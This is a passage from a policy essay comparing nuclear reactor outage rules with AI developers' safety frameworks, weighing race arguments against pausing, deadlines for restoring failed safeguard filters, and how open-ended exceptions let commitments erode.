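The NRC allows extra time partly because shutting a reactor down carries its own risk. AI developers argue that pausing would let less careful rivals take the lead. In both arguments, the cautious step may increase the danger, but the evidence for them is very different.

Engineers can model the shutdown risk for a particular plant and failure, as they did for Grand Gulf. The result may be wrong, but another analyst can check it, and it does not depend on how carefully someone else runs a reactor in a neighboring state.

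A developer that pauses has to judge whether customers or researchers would move to a rival, whether that rival is less careful, and whether the loss would last. In Hatz's account, Stafford and colleagues modelled races between developers and found that closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous, and that investing in safety could increase risk by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner. Their work shows that the developers' worry is coherent, but a general model of a race cannot predict what would happen if a particular company stopped for a particular week.

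The argument is also circular in a way that the nuclear one is not. If every company measures its own risk against its competitors', each can cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this practice at several companies and warns that it could weaken standards across the industry over time.

Competition has little bearing on the two filters, because the developer would lose only its newest model's advantage over an older one for a day or so. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released a new flagship model in November. That makes it hard to argue that a company cannot withstand a pause of a few days, though one example does not prove that pauses do little harm.

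A developer that wants to rely on the argument could make it easier to test by stating, before any safeguard fails, what kind of rival it is worried about, what advantage it expects to lose and what evidence would change its mind. The exception could then end when that evidence appeared, much as Turkey Point's permission was to end once the grid could do without the plant.

Some risks of stopping an AI model are closer to those of shutting down a reactor. Security teams may use a model to find and fix software flaws, and hospitals may come to depend on one. Anterola and colleagues left the defensive benefits of AI out of their cyber estimate and called this a gap to fill. The losses from stopping a model depend on its users, so a developer could study them in advance, and falling back to an older model would reduce them.

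### Whether fixed clauses are premature

The best argument against writing such clauses now is that nobody understands the safeguards well enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, over half of them announced that year, and attributed the differences between the frameworks to the field's early stage. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) favours starting with broad principles for advanced AI and making them more specific as knowledge improves. It gives US nuclear regulation as an example of a system built on specific rules, though one that has moved towards principles over time.

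A time limit that is too short gives staff a reason to declare a doubtful filter operable, while engineers may come to treat one that is too long as an allowance, as reactor licensees did for maintenance. A formal record of breaches might also make companies less candid. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August disclosures, praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to. A company that expected a penalty for each problem it revealed might look less hard for problems.

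A deadline would not have closed the eleven-month gap either, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it. Tests and better controls would have helped more. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections, much as an interlock stops an operator from opening the wrong valve.

A commitment with an open-ended exception is very hard to break. If a developer may use an interim measure until the real safeguard is ready, it can go six years without the safeguard and still keep its promise. Outsiders cannot tell a slow repair from an abandoned one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a similar problem with the frameworks as a whole. Some commitments seemed to have weakened without a clear justification, and without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders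 could not easily tell whether a developer had revised a commitment sensibly or backed away from it.

The state of the science is a good reason to distrust the 72 hours in the hypothetical clause, but a much weaker reason to have no deadline. A developer can name a safe state, test its filters every hour, and record how long one was out of service without knowing the probability of a biological attack. It could also publish a provisional limit based on its own repair times and revise it with each new model. Letting someone else refuse an extension would be harder, because no outside evaluator now has that power. A developer could grant it by contract, but no developer appears to have done so.
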